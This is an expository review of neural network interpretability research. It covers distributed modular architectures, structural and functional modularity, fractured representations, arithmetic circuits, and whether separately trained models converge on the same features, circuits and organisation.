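The router in a mixture-of-experts model has a narrow choice because the designers fix the order of the layers. *Towards Distributed Neural Architectures* (Cowsik, He and Gromov, 2025) removes most of that order. Its networks start as a pool of modules, each usually a complete transformer layer. At every step, a router sends each token to one or two modules, and a token can visit the same module twice. Attention works only among tokens in the same module at the same step, so the router also controls which tokens can exchange information.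 The researchers used no load-balancing penalty because they wanted to see what structure training would produce without one.

They did have to keep some of the old design. Training worked much better when every token first passed through one or two fixed layers. The language models then performed about as well as an ordinary transformer:

| Model | Prediction penalty |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 2.720 |
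| One module per step | 2.754 |
| Two modules per step | 2.674 |
| Ordinary transformer with 30% fewer layers | 2.772 |
| Two modules per step, trained to skip about 30% of them | 2.784 |

The best of these networks used slightly more parameters per token than the ordinary transformer (433 million against 406 million) and stored about 50% more parameters in total, so its better performance isn't clearly due to routing. Learning what to skip worked no better than removing layers from an ordinary model.

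Some of the learned routes are easy to interpret. In one language model, the first router sent punctuation to one module, word fragments to another, and groups of related words, such as "breakfast", "lunch" and "dinner", to a third. In image models, patches along the edge of an object often took a different path from background patches. Cowsik and colleagues also found that a few paths were very common and most were rare, in a regular mathematical pattern, but networks with random weights had almost the same pattern. Image networks with random weights also grouped similar patches, but they matched patches that looked nearly identical, while trained networks used more abstract features such as edges. The researchers interpreted routes mostly from the tokens that follow them and did not remove modules to test what each one does.

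The most informative result about design comes from networks whose pool contained separate attention and MLP modules. The trained networks used more attention in the early steps and more MLPs in the later ones, rather than pairing one of each as the standard transformer layer does.

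## Whether trained networks divide into modules with interfaces

Cowsik and colleagues built modules into their networks, and training determined how they were arranged. An ordinary dense network starts with no such divisions within its layers, so any modules there must come from training. A full workspace in Claude would also need such modules, and nobody has yet shown that Claude has them.

A network can be modular in two senses. It is structurally modular if its neurons form groups with strong connections within them and weak connections between them. It is functionally modular if one part does one job and the network reuses that part wherever the job arises. Neither implies the other, because a tightly connected group might do several unrelated jobs, and the weights for a single job might be scattered across the network. A module in Parnas's sense needs both a job and a narrow interface.

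### Counting the connections that leave a group

The usual measure of structural modularity is the normalised cut, or n-cut. For a division of the neurons into groups X₁ to Xₖ,

n-cut = Σ W(Xᵢ) / vol(Xᵢ)

W(Xᵢ) is the total weight of the connections that leave group i. vol(Xᵢ) is the total weight of all the connections at each neuron, summed over the neurons in the group. A connection inside the group therefore counts twice, once at each end.

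Suppose neurons A1 and B1 in one layer connect to A2 and B2 in the next with these weights:

| | A2 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 4 | 1 |
| B1 | 1 | 4 |

If the groups are {A1, A2} and {B1, B2}, each has a volume of 10, with a weight of 2 leaving it. The n-cut is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. Dividing by the number of groups gives 0.2, so on average 20 percent of a group's connection weight leads out of it. If the same four weights are shuffled so that A1 has both 4s and B1 has both 1s, the best division into two groups has an n-cut of 1.10. Comparing a network with shuffled copies of itself therefore shows whether its groups depend on how its weights are arranged or would appear however the same weights were arranged.

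Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, applied this measure to image classifiers, using an algorithm that searches for a good division into 12 groups. Dividing their scores by 12 gives the average share of connection weight that leads out of a group:

| Network | Trained | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| MLP that recognises handwritten digits | 83.5% | 84.7% |
| The same, with 90% of its weights pruned away | 74.0% | 76.5% |
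| The same, pruned and trained with random neurons switched off (dropout) | 69.6% | 77.1% |
| Pruned MLP that memorised random labels for random images | 72.9% | 76.3% |
| VGG-16, a large image classifier | 65.0% | 68.4% |
| Inception-V3, another large image classifier | 24.2% | 24.5% |

All these trained networks were more clusterable than their shuffled copies, but usually not by much. Even with pruning and dropout, about 70 percent of a typical group's connection weight goes outside the group, so the groups hardly have narrow interfaces. Small convolutional networks, however, mostly clustered no better than their shuffled copies, and MLPs trained with a penalty on the absolute size of their weights clustered much less well.

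Inception-V3 has by far the most modular score, but shuffling its weights barely changes it. Filan and colleagues attribute this to the network's modular layout, so the modularity comes from its designers rather than from training. In another experiment, they put two digits side by side and trained networks either to name the digit when both were the same or to add two different digits, modulo 10. Adding encourages neurons to form groups, because separate neurons can process each digit before the network combines the results. After pruning, the n-cut was 0.72 below the average for shuffled weights in networks that added digits, and only 0.11 below it in the others.

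The network that memorised random labels clustered about as well as the pruned digit recogniser, even though its data contained no regularities that a module could capture. Networks that failed to memorise random labels clustered no better than shuffled versions of themselves. Grouping therefore seems to accompany learning of any kind, including rote learning, and may not reflect regularities in the data.

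### Separate weights for the same sum

In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) searched for modules by their function. They froze a trained network, chose a subtask, and trained an on-off switch for every weight, with a penalty for leaving weights on. The weights that stay on are the part of the network used for that subtask. The researchers looked for specialisation (different weights for different jobs) and reuse (the same weights whenever the same job comes up).

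Networks that learned to add and multiply numbers showed some specialisation, using partly separate weights for the two operations, especially in the middle layers, although both operations had the same inputs and outputs.

The researchers found little reuse, however. They trained networks to compute both a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for each sum. A programmer would write one addition function and call it twice. When the researchers removed the weights that a recurrent network used for a + b, its accuracy on that sum fell to 2 percent but stayed at 100 percent on c + d, so the network had learned addition separately for each pair. Giving it the two pairs one after the other, so that a single adder could have handled both, made almost no difference.

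Csordás and colleagues suggest that routing is the obstacle. In an ordinary network, the weights that carry numbers to an adder also transform them, and training rarely finds weights that deliver both pairs in the same format. A transformer that had learned to translate commands such as "jump twice" into "JUMP JUMP" also failed a related test, although attention might make routing easier. The researchers trained switches on only some of the command combinations. These were enough to work out all the rules, yet the switches removed weights that the network needed for other combinations.

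In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) point out that this experiment did not test for the part that performs a single operation, such as "repeat". They tested for such parts with odd-one-out puzzles. In one puzzle, three of four images show a shape inside another and touching it, and the network has to pick the fourth image. It could check "inside" and "touching" separately, or compare each image with a template of the combination.

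After training a network on the puzzle, they used the switch method to find a subnetwork for "inside". If the network checks the two conditions separately, this subnetwork should do better when the odd image breaks the "inside" rule than when it breaks the "touching" rule. The full network without this subnetwork should show the opposite pattern. If the network uses a template instead, neither difference should appear.

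Lepori and colleagues found the predicted differences in image networks and in a small BERT model that judged grammatical agreement, though not for every condition. One image network had a compact part for "touching", while its method for counting shapes was more spread out. Three sets of results were no stronger than those the same procedure produced in networks with random weights. The other results were stronger, and they are the best candidates for learned modules because the puzzles did not require separate parts. Pretraining on general text made the language results more consistent, but pretraining the image networks gave no clear benefit.

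The two papers are compatible because a network can have a separate part for "inside" in one puzzle and still learn a second copy of it for another puzzle. Lepori and colleagues did not test for such copies.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

Kumar, Clune and colleagues argue in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) that this kind of duplication may be widespread. They call a representation fractured if it splits a single concept into disconnected, redundant pieces, and entangled if behaviours that should be independent affect one another. They compare a network with such representations to a program full of copy-pasted code. They call the opposite a unified factored representation, which has one mechanism for each regularity and keeps independent behaviours separate.

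Their main evidence is a pair of small networks that draw almost identical pictures of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. One came from Picbreeder, a website where people chose their favourites from 15 images and a program mutated the networks that drew them to produce the next set. For the other, the researchers kept the layout of the Picbreeder network, gave it random weights, and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the skull.

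Since the only input is a position, each neuron's activity can also be drawn as a picture. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers, and some neurons correspond to the eyes, nose or mouth. In the trained network, nothing is symmetric until the final layer, and most neurons show irregular patches. Changing one weight in the Picbreeder network can widen the mouth or close one eye without altering the rest of the skull, whereas changing any weight in the trained network only distorts the picture.

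Kumar and colleagues also checked whether the trained network has the same tidy features along directions that combine several neurons. They looked at the main directions of variation in the activations, and changed many weights at once in random directions. Only the Picbreeder skull still varied in meaningful ways.

The comparison shows that good output does not guarantee good organisation. But training a network on only one picture does little to encourage it to represent symmetry once and reuse it. The Picbreeder network also had a very different history, because its ancestors became symmetric between iterations 20 and 36, long before any of them looked like a skull. Kumar and colleagues accept that training on many skulls might produce a unified representation, but they think it might equally produce more fracturing with a lower penalty.

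Their evidence from language models is mostly behavioural. GPT-3 added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in all three trials, but got the same sum wrong every time when it was about chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. An image generator that OpenAI released in 2025 could draw a man with an extra thumb but not an ape with one. Separate routines would explain these failures, but so would a single shared routine that received bad input about ducks or apes. Correct outputs are equally ambiguous, as the skulls show.

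### Getting gradient descent to reuse things

In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) reply in part that gradient descent can find reusable structure, but only in networks with suitable wiring and depth. When they kept the sparse wiring of a Picbreeder network and retrained the remaining weights, some of the symmetry came back. They also took a fully connected network and repeatedly removed neurons that duplicated others in the same layer, retraining after each round. This cut one network from 5,477 weights to 343 and left it with more symmetric features. Three standard pruning methods did not produce this gain in symmetry at the same network size.

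The score is the share of an AI model's weights that can change slightly while the model still recognises a given picture. A weight that hardly matters would also count, so the score partly measures robustness. The score peaked at a different depth for each picture.

Another approach is to reward regularity directly. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, trained a second network to compress and rebuild the first network's activations, and penalised the first network when this was difficult. Networks trained this way to draw a butterfly had visibly more regular features. The method also helped a small transformer learn division modulo 97, a task on which networks often memorise the training examples long before they can solve new ones. The transformer reached 99 percent accuracy on new problems in about a twelfth of the usual training steps. The penalty induced this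 regularity, and the faster learning is some evidence that it is useful.

Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, ran something close to Parnas's test for modules. They built networks by hand to compute y = |x|, with one weight controlling the slope on both sides of zero. They then trained these networks on positive inputs only, repeatedly moving the slope to a new value and back. On negative inputs, the hand-built networks kept the original function much better than networks that had learned it by gradient descent. Picbreeder networks had a similar advantage on images. The protection failed when the new slope was too far from the old one, because the training steps broke the shared mechanism.

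This kind of organisation may not require human taste. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) describes a version of Picbreeder in which AI models chose the images. The network that generated one of the resulting skull images was less fractured than networks trained by gradient descent, but it had no separate controls for features such as the mouth and eyes.

### Arithmetic by many small rules

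The best-known evidence against tidy modules in language models comes from arithmetic. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied four models on prompts such as "226 − 68 =". In Llama3-8B, activation patching identified a circuit that accounted for 96 percent of the model's performance. A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where MLP layers produce the answer. About 200 neurons in each of the later layers, or 1.5 percent of the layer, were enough for this last step.

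Each of these neurons responds to a simple pattern in the numbers, and many directly raise the scores of answers that fit it. One is active for subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180. Suppose a second neuron favours results that end in 8, and a third favours results from 155 to 165. Each raises the scores of some wrong answers, but only 158 gets a boost from all three. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91 percent of the most important neurons to rules of this general kind, and concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" instead of an algorithm. Researchers have described something similar in a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. According to Kumar and colleagues, one of its rules updates three particular squares only after one particular move.

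Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, give a more unified account of how three language models add. They found that the models represent numbers along a helix, which rises steadily as it circles, and add two numbers by combining their helices. The circular part works like a clock, on which eight hours after 7 is 3. The two accounts may partly describe the same neurons. If a helix makes one turn every ten numbers, a neuron that responds to a particular angle will look like a rule for results that end in a particular digit, such as 8.

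Arithmetic could be a module even if the network does it with a bag of heuristics, just as a programmer could implement subtraction as a table of answers without affecting the rest of the program. The circuit in Llama3-8B also has something like an interface, because the numbers arrive through a few attention heads and the answer leaves from one position. A second set of neurons that does the same subtraction inside, say, a word problem would be evidence against a module. Nikankin and colleagues tested only bare arithmetic problems, so their results can't settle this. They found that about 45 percent of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it, which is evidence of specialisation.

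### Large language models and sparse designs

*Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) comes closer to testing for reuse. Its experiments copy the model's representation of an unstated intermediate item from one type of problem into another, then measure the effect on the answer. Gemma-2-27B's mechanism for working out this item partly carries over between problem types, whereas the 2-billion-parameter version has only a weak and noisy form of it. Larger models may reuse more, but two models from one family can't establish a trend.

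Other parts of a model may overlap only partly. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) compares the matrix that turns tokens into vectors with the one that turns vectors back into token scores. On a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical), Pythia models scored between 0.23 and 0.35, with no clear trend as they got larger. GPT-2 scored 1, but only because its designers used the same matrix for both.

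The clearest separation in language models so far comes from changing how they are trained. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), OpenAI researchers forced most of the weights throughout a transformer to be zero. For a set of simple tasks, the circuits they found were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predict text about equally well. Removing a circuit's few components severely damaged performance on its task. A circuit would count as a module only if removing it also left performance on other tasks largely unharmed.

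The small circuits in these models result from a constraint that forced most connections to zero, though training determined which ones remained. The dense models serve as a control, and their much larger circuits suggest that ordinary training doesn't produce this degree of separation. The researchers also trained linear maps that translate between a sparse model's activations and those of an existing dense model, which might eventually let them use the readable circuits to study the dense one.

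Sparsity also makes individual weights easier to understand. In a dense model, one weight can take part in many circuits and do something different in each. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in dense models.

*The Dragon Hatchling* (2025) presents a language model built as a network of interacting, neuron-like particles whose connections form a modular graph. Because this architecture differs so much from an ordinary transformer, it is at best an induced match. Shuffling the trained weights can test whether the modularity comes from training. If the graph stays almost as modular, as Inception-V3's did, the modularity is built into the architecture.

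## Whether separately trained models arrive at the same organisation

The two skull networks produced almost the same picture with very different internal structures, but they also had very different histories. Researchers can learn what ordinary training tends to produce only by training networks more than once, using the same method or methods that differ in a known way, and comparing the results. Many of the structures described so far come from one model or a few close relatives, so some could be accidents of a single run.

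Universality is the claim that separately trained networks agree. It covers three claims of rising strength:

- **Same features.** The networks represent the same things, such as whether a noun is plural.
- **Same circuits.** They compute and use those features by the same steps.
- **Same organisation.** They also arrange the steps in the same way, including which parts share information, in what order, and whether one part serves several jobs.

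Suppose networks A, B and C all learn to compute both a + b and c + d, and all three represent the digits of each number. A and B add digit by digit and carry, while C looks up each sum in a memorised table. All three have the same features, but only A and B have the same circuit. A and B still differ in organisation if A uses one adder for both sums and B has a separate copy for each, as in the networks that Csordás and colleagues studied. An auditor who wants to know in advance where a model keeps its intermediate results needs evidence that separately trained models share the same organisation, but most of the published evidence is about whether they share features.

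### From curve detectors to clocks

The modern form of the claim comes from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay on image classifiers. They found neurons that respond to curves at a particular angle in four different architectures, along with neurons that respond to a boundary between fine detail and blur. Such neurons also appeared in models trained on photographs of places instead of the usual ImageNet collection.

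Olah and colleagues called this evidence anecdotal and described a stricter test. Researchers would have to show that the features are the same and not just correlated, since detectors for fur and for dogs' bodies are active on many of the same pictures. They would then have to find matching features across several layers and check that the weights between them have the same structure. Olah and colleagues warned that researchers would have to concentrate on a handful of important models and "hope they stop changing every year" if universality were mostly false.

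Small networks made stricter tests possible. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks to combine the elements of mathematical groups, such as the rotations of a shape. The networks consistently learned variants of one general algorithm, but which variants each network learned, and in what order, was arbitrary. The researchers called this mixed evidence for universality.

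A simpler task in the same family is modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 10 + 3 = 1. Neel Nanda and others had already found a network that solves it by treating numbers as angles. On a 12-hour clock, the number n sits at 30n degrees on a circle, so 10 is at 300 degrees, with coordinates (0.5, −0.87), and 3 is at 90 degrees, with coordinates (0, 1). The network adds the angles by multiplying coordinates:

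(x₁x₂ − y₁y₂, x₁y₂ + y₁x₂) = (0.87, 0.5)

That point is at 30 degrees, which is the position of 1.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that some networks place the numbers on the same kind of circle but add them differently, by taking the midpoint between the two numbers. For 10 and 3, the midpoint is (0.25, 0.07), at an angle of 15 degrees. Doubling that angle gives 30 degrees, which is again 1. For 6 and 7, which also add to 1, the midpoint lies in the opposite direction, at 195 degrees, and doubling gives 390 degrees, which is 30 degrees after a full turn. The midpoints for each answer fall on one line through the centre, and these lines cut the disc into slices like a pizza's.

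The two methods give the right answer different scores. The clock's score is always 1, while the pizza's score is the midpoint's distance from the centre:

| Sum | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| 6 + 7 = 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 10 + 3 = 1 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 10 + 4 = 2 | 1 | 0 |

The pizza method fails on the last sum because 10 and 4 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre, just as it is for 9 and 3. Networks avoid this problem by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, because two numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. Zhong and colleagues used addition modulo 59, and one of their pizza networks got 33 percent of sums right when they left it only one circle and 91 percent when they left it three.

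The clock algorithm needs multiplication, which attention can supply, while the pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, which an MLP layer can easily compute. When Zhong and colleagues varied attention strength and network width but kept the training data the same, the learned algorithm switched sharply from one to the other. Separately trained models can therefore share features but use different circuits, and an apparently minor design choice can decide which circuit appears.

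*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) replies that both kinds of network carry out the same, more abstract algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem shows that remainders can identify a number. For example, 7 is the only number below 12 that leaves 1 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 4. In both kinds of network, each group of neurons supports a roughly evenly spaced set of answers, such as every fourth number, and the right answer is the one that all the groups support. This description seems accurate but is coarser, so anyone testing for universality has to choose the level of description in advance.

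### Agreement about features

The broadest claim about features is the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. According to this hypothesis, models converge on a shared statistical representation of the world as they become more capable, even if they differ in architecture or training data, or if one processes text and another processes images. Researchers test this by giving two models the same items and comparing how close together each model places them. If both models place "apple" near "pear" and far from "tax", they represent those three items similarly.

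*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) showed that the usual similarity scores rise with model size even without real agreement. One reason is that researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other. Two 12-layer models offer 144 chances of a high score, and two 48-layer models offer 2,304. When the paper corrected each comparison for the score expected by chance, the apparent convergence in overall geometry largely disappeared, but agreement about which items are close neighbours remained. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) separates the relations between items from the distances between them, and its subtitle summarises the result as "structure over geometry".

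The remaining evidence is useful but limited. Two models that both place "apple" near "pear" have learned something similar about fruit, but they may still use quite different circuits, and only one of them may have a shared workspace.

Even when separately trained models share a feature, they may have less in common than it suggests. Many language models represent numbers with patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10, which researchers had taken as a sign that the models know about last digits. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found the same patterns in transformers, several other kinds of language model, and simple word vectors. They also found them in counts of how often each number occurs in the training text, which involve no model.

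They then checked whether a linear probe could read the last digit from a number's vector. A pattern that repeats every ten numbers doesn't guarantee this. Suppose a model represents each number as its last digit plus B times the number of tens. If B is 0.01, then 23 becomes 3.02 and 83 becomes 3.08, so numbers ending in 3 are close together. If B is 10, they become 23 and 83, which are far apart, with numbers ending in other digits between them. The repeating pattern is equally strong in both cases because it depends only on the average value for each last digit.

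Fu and colleagues trained models of about 300 million parameters on identical text and scored the probes from 0 (guessing) to 100 (perfect):

| Model or change to the text | Score for the last digit |
|---|---|
| Transformer | 85 |
| Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent network of a recent type | 78 |
| LSTM, an older recurrent network | about 0 |
| Transformer, only one number in each passage | 45 |
| Transformer, numbers swapped between passages | 29 |
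| Transformer, every number replaced at random according to its overall frequency | about 0 |

The repeating pattern was present in every row. It was stronger in the LSTM than in the transformer, but the probe could read nothing from the LSTM's pattern. Adding residual connections to the LSTM made the last digit readable. A feature that seems to arise in any model trained on text can therefore depend on whether the designers provided a shared stream.

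In the same study, transformers trained only on addition diverged between runs when the task left them more choice. When long numbers were split into three-digit tokens, the model had to compute each token of the answer modulo 1,000, and different runs ended up with the same representation. When every number fitted into one token, the task didn't require remainders, and the representation varied with the random seed (which sets the starting weights) and the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes).

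### One bus, many private formats

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) provides the closest comparison of repeated runs, covering nine runs of Pythia-70m and ten of a transformer with 104,448 parameters. McCann trained a sparse autoencoder on one Pythia run and tested it on the others. In most layers, it reconstructed their activations less accurately than a constant guess of the average would. After McCann fitted a single rotation between each pair of runs and applied it to the activations, the same autoencoder accounted for 85 to 99 percent of the variance.

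The rotations looked exactly like random ones, as expected when the architecture gives no direction in the stream a fixed meaning. Every run has the same built-in bus, but nothing makes two runs use the same message format. A direction that means "plural" in one run is therefore meaningless in another until it is translated into that run's format.

The reconstruction scores exaggerate how well the translation works. In the small transformer, the rotated activations scored 0.98 to 0.99, but random noise with the same average and spread scored 0.94 to 0.98. A high score therefore shows mainly that the activations have a similar overall shape. A more informative test is whether a feature is active on the same words in both runs. In Pythia, the average correlation was nearly zero before the rotation and 0.25 to 0.44 after it, depending on the layer, so the runs share some features but clearly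 not all.

In the study, at least 99 percent of the dictionary entries at Pythia's intermediate layers had a close match in another run's dictionary without any rotation, with an average similarity above 0.9. This is puzzling because, if the runs differ by a random rotation, the best match among about 4,000 directions in 512 dimensions should have a similarity below 0.2. The autoencoders may have started from the same random values, with many entries hardly changing during training, but this is a guess. McCann concludes that such matches, which earlier studies relied on, cannot establish universality by themselves.

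### Agreement about circuits

McCann also tested whether knowledge of one run's circuits carries over to another. The small transformer reads sequences of three kinds of bracket and tracks how deeply the brackets are nested and whether the sequence is still valid. McCann gave five runs the same fixed input and output weights to make them as comparable as possible, and they behaved almost identically. McCann then matched up their components and used the effect of removing each of ten components in one run to predict the effect of removing its counterpart in the others. The correlations were between 0.52 and 0.69, so the first run accounted for roughly a quarter to a half of the variation in the others and was a useful but unreliable guide to them.

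Attention heads show something similar on a larger scale. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained 26 variants of a GPT-style model, training each smaller variant 50 times and each 12-layer variant five times. They matched each head in one run with the head in the same layer of another run whose attention over 100 prompts was most similar. In an eight-layer model, the average similarity was close to 1 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth. The middle layers were the least consistent in the deeper models, and the gap grew with depth. An optimiser that keeps the weights small made heads more consistent with almost no loss in performance.

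The middle heads were also the least similar to one another within a single run. This partly explains the dip, because a head with many near-duplicates in its layer is easier to match than a specialist. Two unrelated heads would also score highly if both used the first token as an attention sink, so a similarity of 0.70 doesn't mean 70 percent agreement. The residual stream was more consistent between runs than the heads, although it was measured with a different score that ignores rotations. If that comparison holds, separate runs may put similar information in the residual stream but divide the work of producing it differently.

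Researchers have to find out how much their own method varies before they attribute a difference to the models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) ran an automatic circuit finder three times on the same Pythia-70m model under each of five conditions. Of the connections that seemed specific to one condition, 87 percent appeared in only one run, while 82 percent of those common to all five conditions appeared in all three. Running the method once on each of two identical models would therefore have produced many false differences, alongside a stable set of shared connections.

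Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and take shared components to mean a shared algorithm. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of whole heads and layers overlap even between unrelated tasks, such as addition and the ARC reasoning benchmark, whereas circuits made of individual neurons are specific to their task. If two tasks in one model can share most of their components without sharing an algorithm, two models can too.

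### Cores

In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) compares models without matching their components. Schiffman looks for a small set of directions that vary a lot across inputs and also affect the answer, and calls this set a core if the model can still do the task with only those directions and fails without them.

Three small transformers learned to predict a sequence that moves among four states with fixed probabilities. Their weights had almost nothing in common. In each, a core of three dimensions out of 64 was enough for the task. The cores were nearly perpendicular to one another, but a linear map converted one into another almost perfectly, and the same equation described how each core changed from one step to the next.

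The task itself explains this agreement, because any network that solves the task has to track the current state, and three numbers are enough to tell four states apart. Fitting the equation directly to the sequence, without a network, would give the same result. The agreement shows that the method works despite differences in coordinates, but it provides little evidence about which of several workable designs training tends to produce.

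Results from six large language models are more informative. The models come from four families (GPT-2, Llama, Gemma and Qwen) and have between 124 million and 32 billion parameters. In each model, a single direction controls whether the verb is singular or plural. After "The key next to the cabinets", reversing that direction in one model lowered the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75. Across families, correlations between the models' positions along this direction ranged from 0.62 to 0.94. However, any model that writes grammatical English has to represent whether a noun is singular or plural, so these results are mainly evidence of a shared feature rather than a shared organisation.

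Schiffman then studied the task that Merullo and colleagues had used with GPT-2, where the model has to name Mary after reading that John gave a drink to someone. In all six models, one core at the repeated name and another at the last token together performed the task. The first was between 25 and 50 percent of the way through the network, and the second between 72 and 88 percent. Schiffman fitted a matrix that predicts how the second core changes when the first one does. A model's own matrix explained 77 percent of the change on average, a matrix translated from another model explained 60 percent, and matrices with scrambled translations explained none.

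This is the best evidence here that separately trained models share more than features, since it covers two steps, their order, their approximate depth and the relation between them. However, Schiffman chose the two token positions in advance, and the layers between the two steps might compute differently in each model.

### Agreement about organisation

Wilam (2026), in *What, Where, and How*, tested more directly where processing happens in a network by comparing two code-writing models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, on 58 elements of Python and 57 of Rust. For each element, such as a "for" loop, Wilam wrote 50 varied prompts containing it and recorded which neurons were active in all of them. Another set of prompts used the same keyword outside its role, for instance in a comment. If 100 neurons responded to every loop and 90 of them also responded to the keyword outside its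 role, 10 percent would be specific to the concept.

Largely the same elements had the most specific neurons in both models, with rank correlations of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust. For both languages, the specific neurons were most prominent around layers 17 to 19 of 28 in Qwen, but around layers 6 and 7 of 32 in DeepSeek. Across seven pairs of equivalent constructs, DeepSeek shared an average of 39 percent of its specific neurons between Python and Rust, while Qwen shared only 20 percent. Wilam concludes that content is universal but computational organisation is not.

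The second half of that conclusion needs better support. Wilam counted a neuron as active if its output exceeded the same fixed value in both models. Activations differ between models in size and in how fast they grow from layer to layer, so part of the gap could reflect scale. In Qwen, probes could identify the concepts with at least 97.6 percent accuracy at every layer, so the information was present long before the specific neurons became prominent. Wilam tested removing neurons only in Qwen and only for Python, where four of seven concepts gave a clear result. Part of the agreement in the rankings may also come from the prompts, which were the same for both models and make some keywords more ambiguous than others.

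A model's organisation can also change within a single training run. Schiffman trained transformers on addition modulo 53 and found that all of them represented numbers as rotations, but with different sets of circles. When training continued long after the models had mastered the task, their cores grew from about 15 dimensions to 50, and they used nearly all of the 26 possible circles. Weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, caused this growth by favouring solutions that spread the same job over many redundant copies. Two models that start out with different circles might therefore end up organised alike if both train for long enough, even though their answers stay the same.

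### Which agreements count as independent

Nine Pythia runs do not provide nine independent pieces of evidence, because they share an architecture, a training text, a way of splitting text into tokens and an optimiser, and any of these could be the reason they agree. Models from different companies provide only somewhat more independent evidence, because nearly all of them are transformers trained on much of the same public text. Three of Schiffman's six models are different sizes of GPT-2.

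What an agreement can establish depends on what differs between the models:

| Difference between the models | What agreement rules out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | An accident of one run | McCann's Pythia runs |
| Optimiser | An effect of one training rule | Two optimisers in Fu and colleagues' experiments |
| Architecture | An effect of one layout | Fu and colleagues' transformer and Gated DeltaNet |
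| Training data | A regularity in one collection | Olah and colleagues' models trained on ImageNet and on places |

Each example covers only features. The closest thing to a comparison of organisation is the search for a workspace in Qwen, Mamba and looped models. That search gave mixed results, and all of those networks have a residual stream.

A convincing comparison would start by defining the arrangement, for example as "later steps take the intermediate result from one shared set of directions". Researchers would then train networks that differ in one respect at a time, as Fu and colleagues did. Some would have no residual stream, and some would learn from text in another language or from a source the others never saw. The comparison also needs baseline scores from applying the same method twice to one model and from applying it to untrained networks.

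Researchers should keep any translation between models simple, fit it on one task and test it on another. To test it, they should transplant an intermediate result from one network into the other and check that the receiving network carries on correctly. The tasks should include one that two designs solve equally well, such as modular addition. If networks with different architectures and data still learned the same design for that task, neither the task nor a shared architecture could explain the match.

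## Why training might favour the solutions engineers chose

If separately trained networks ended up with the same design for a task that several designs could solve, something in training would have to favour that design. The reasons engineers chose their designs are known, and some of them might still apply when no programmer writes or reads the result.

### What engineers gain

Parnas argued that each module should hide a decision that is likely to change, such as how a program stores characters. He expected this to let separate teams work with little discussion, keep later changes inside one module, and let people understand the system one module at a time. Training involves no teams or readers, so of these benefits, only keeping changes inside one module could matter in training.

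The prediction penalty doesn't measure how easily someone could revise the network later, but the weights do change throughout training. Gradient descent calculates each weight's change as if the others stayed fixed, then changes them all at once. A component that depends on many details of another is therefore more exposed to changes in that component than one that depends on a single stable signal. This is a plausible counterpart to Parnas's reason, but the strength of the effect is unknown.

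Herbert Simon gave another reason in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), using a story about two watchmakers. Their watches have 1,000 parts, and an unfinished assembly falls apart whenever a customer interrupts. Tempus builds each watch in one go. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch. If there is a 1 percent chance of interruption each time a part is added, Tempus completes about one attempt in 23,000, while Hora completes about nine in ten of his ten-part assemblies. Simon concluded that complex systems tend to be nearly decomposable, with strong interactions inside subsystems and weak ones between them.

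Tempus, the watchmaker in Simon's parable, loses his unfinished work when he is interrupted, but a half-trained network keeps its partial progress. The closest counterpart to an interruption is forgetting, in which training on new text damages an old skill. Developers usually mix many kinds of text throughout training, which protects old skills without subsystems. Simon's argument is therefore a weak reason to expect modules in a language model.

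### Counting agreements

A better candidate explanation is that a shared format gives the network less to learn. Suppose 200 components can write a concept to the residual stream and 300 can read it. If every writer-reader pair uses its own format, the network has to learn up to 200 × 300 = 60,000 matches. If they all use one format, each component only has to match that format, so the network has to learn 200 + 300 = 500 matches.

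The saving depends on how many pairs communicate. If each of the 200 writers has its own single reader, private formats take 200 agreements and a shared format takes 400. If training favours economy, it should therefore produce shared formats for widely used concepts and private ones for narrow uses. Claude's J-space and the channels between GPT-2's attention heads fit this prediction, although they come from different models.

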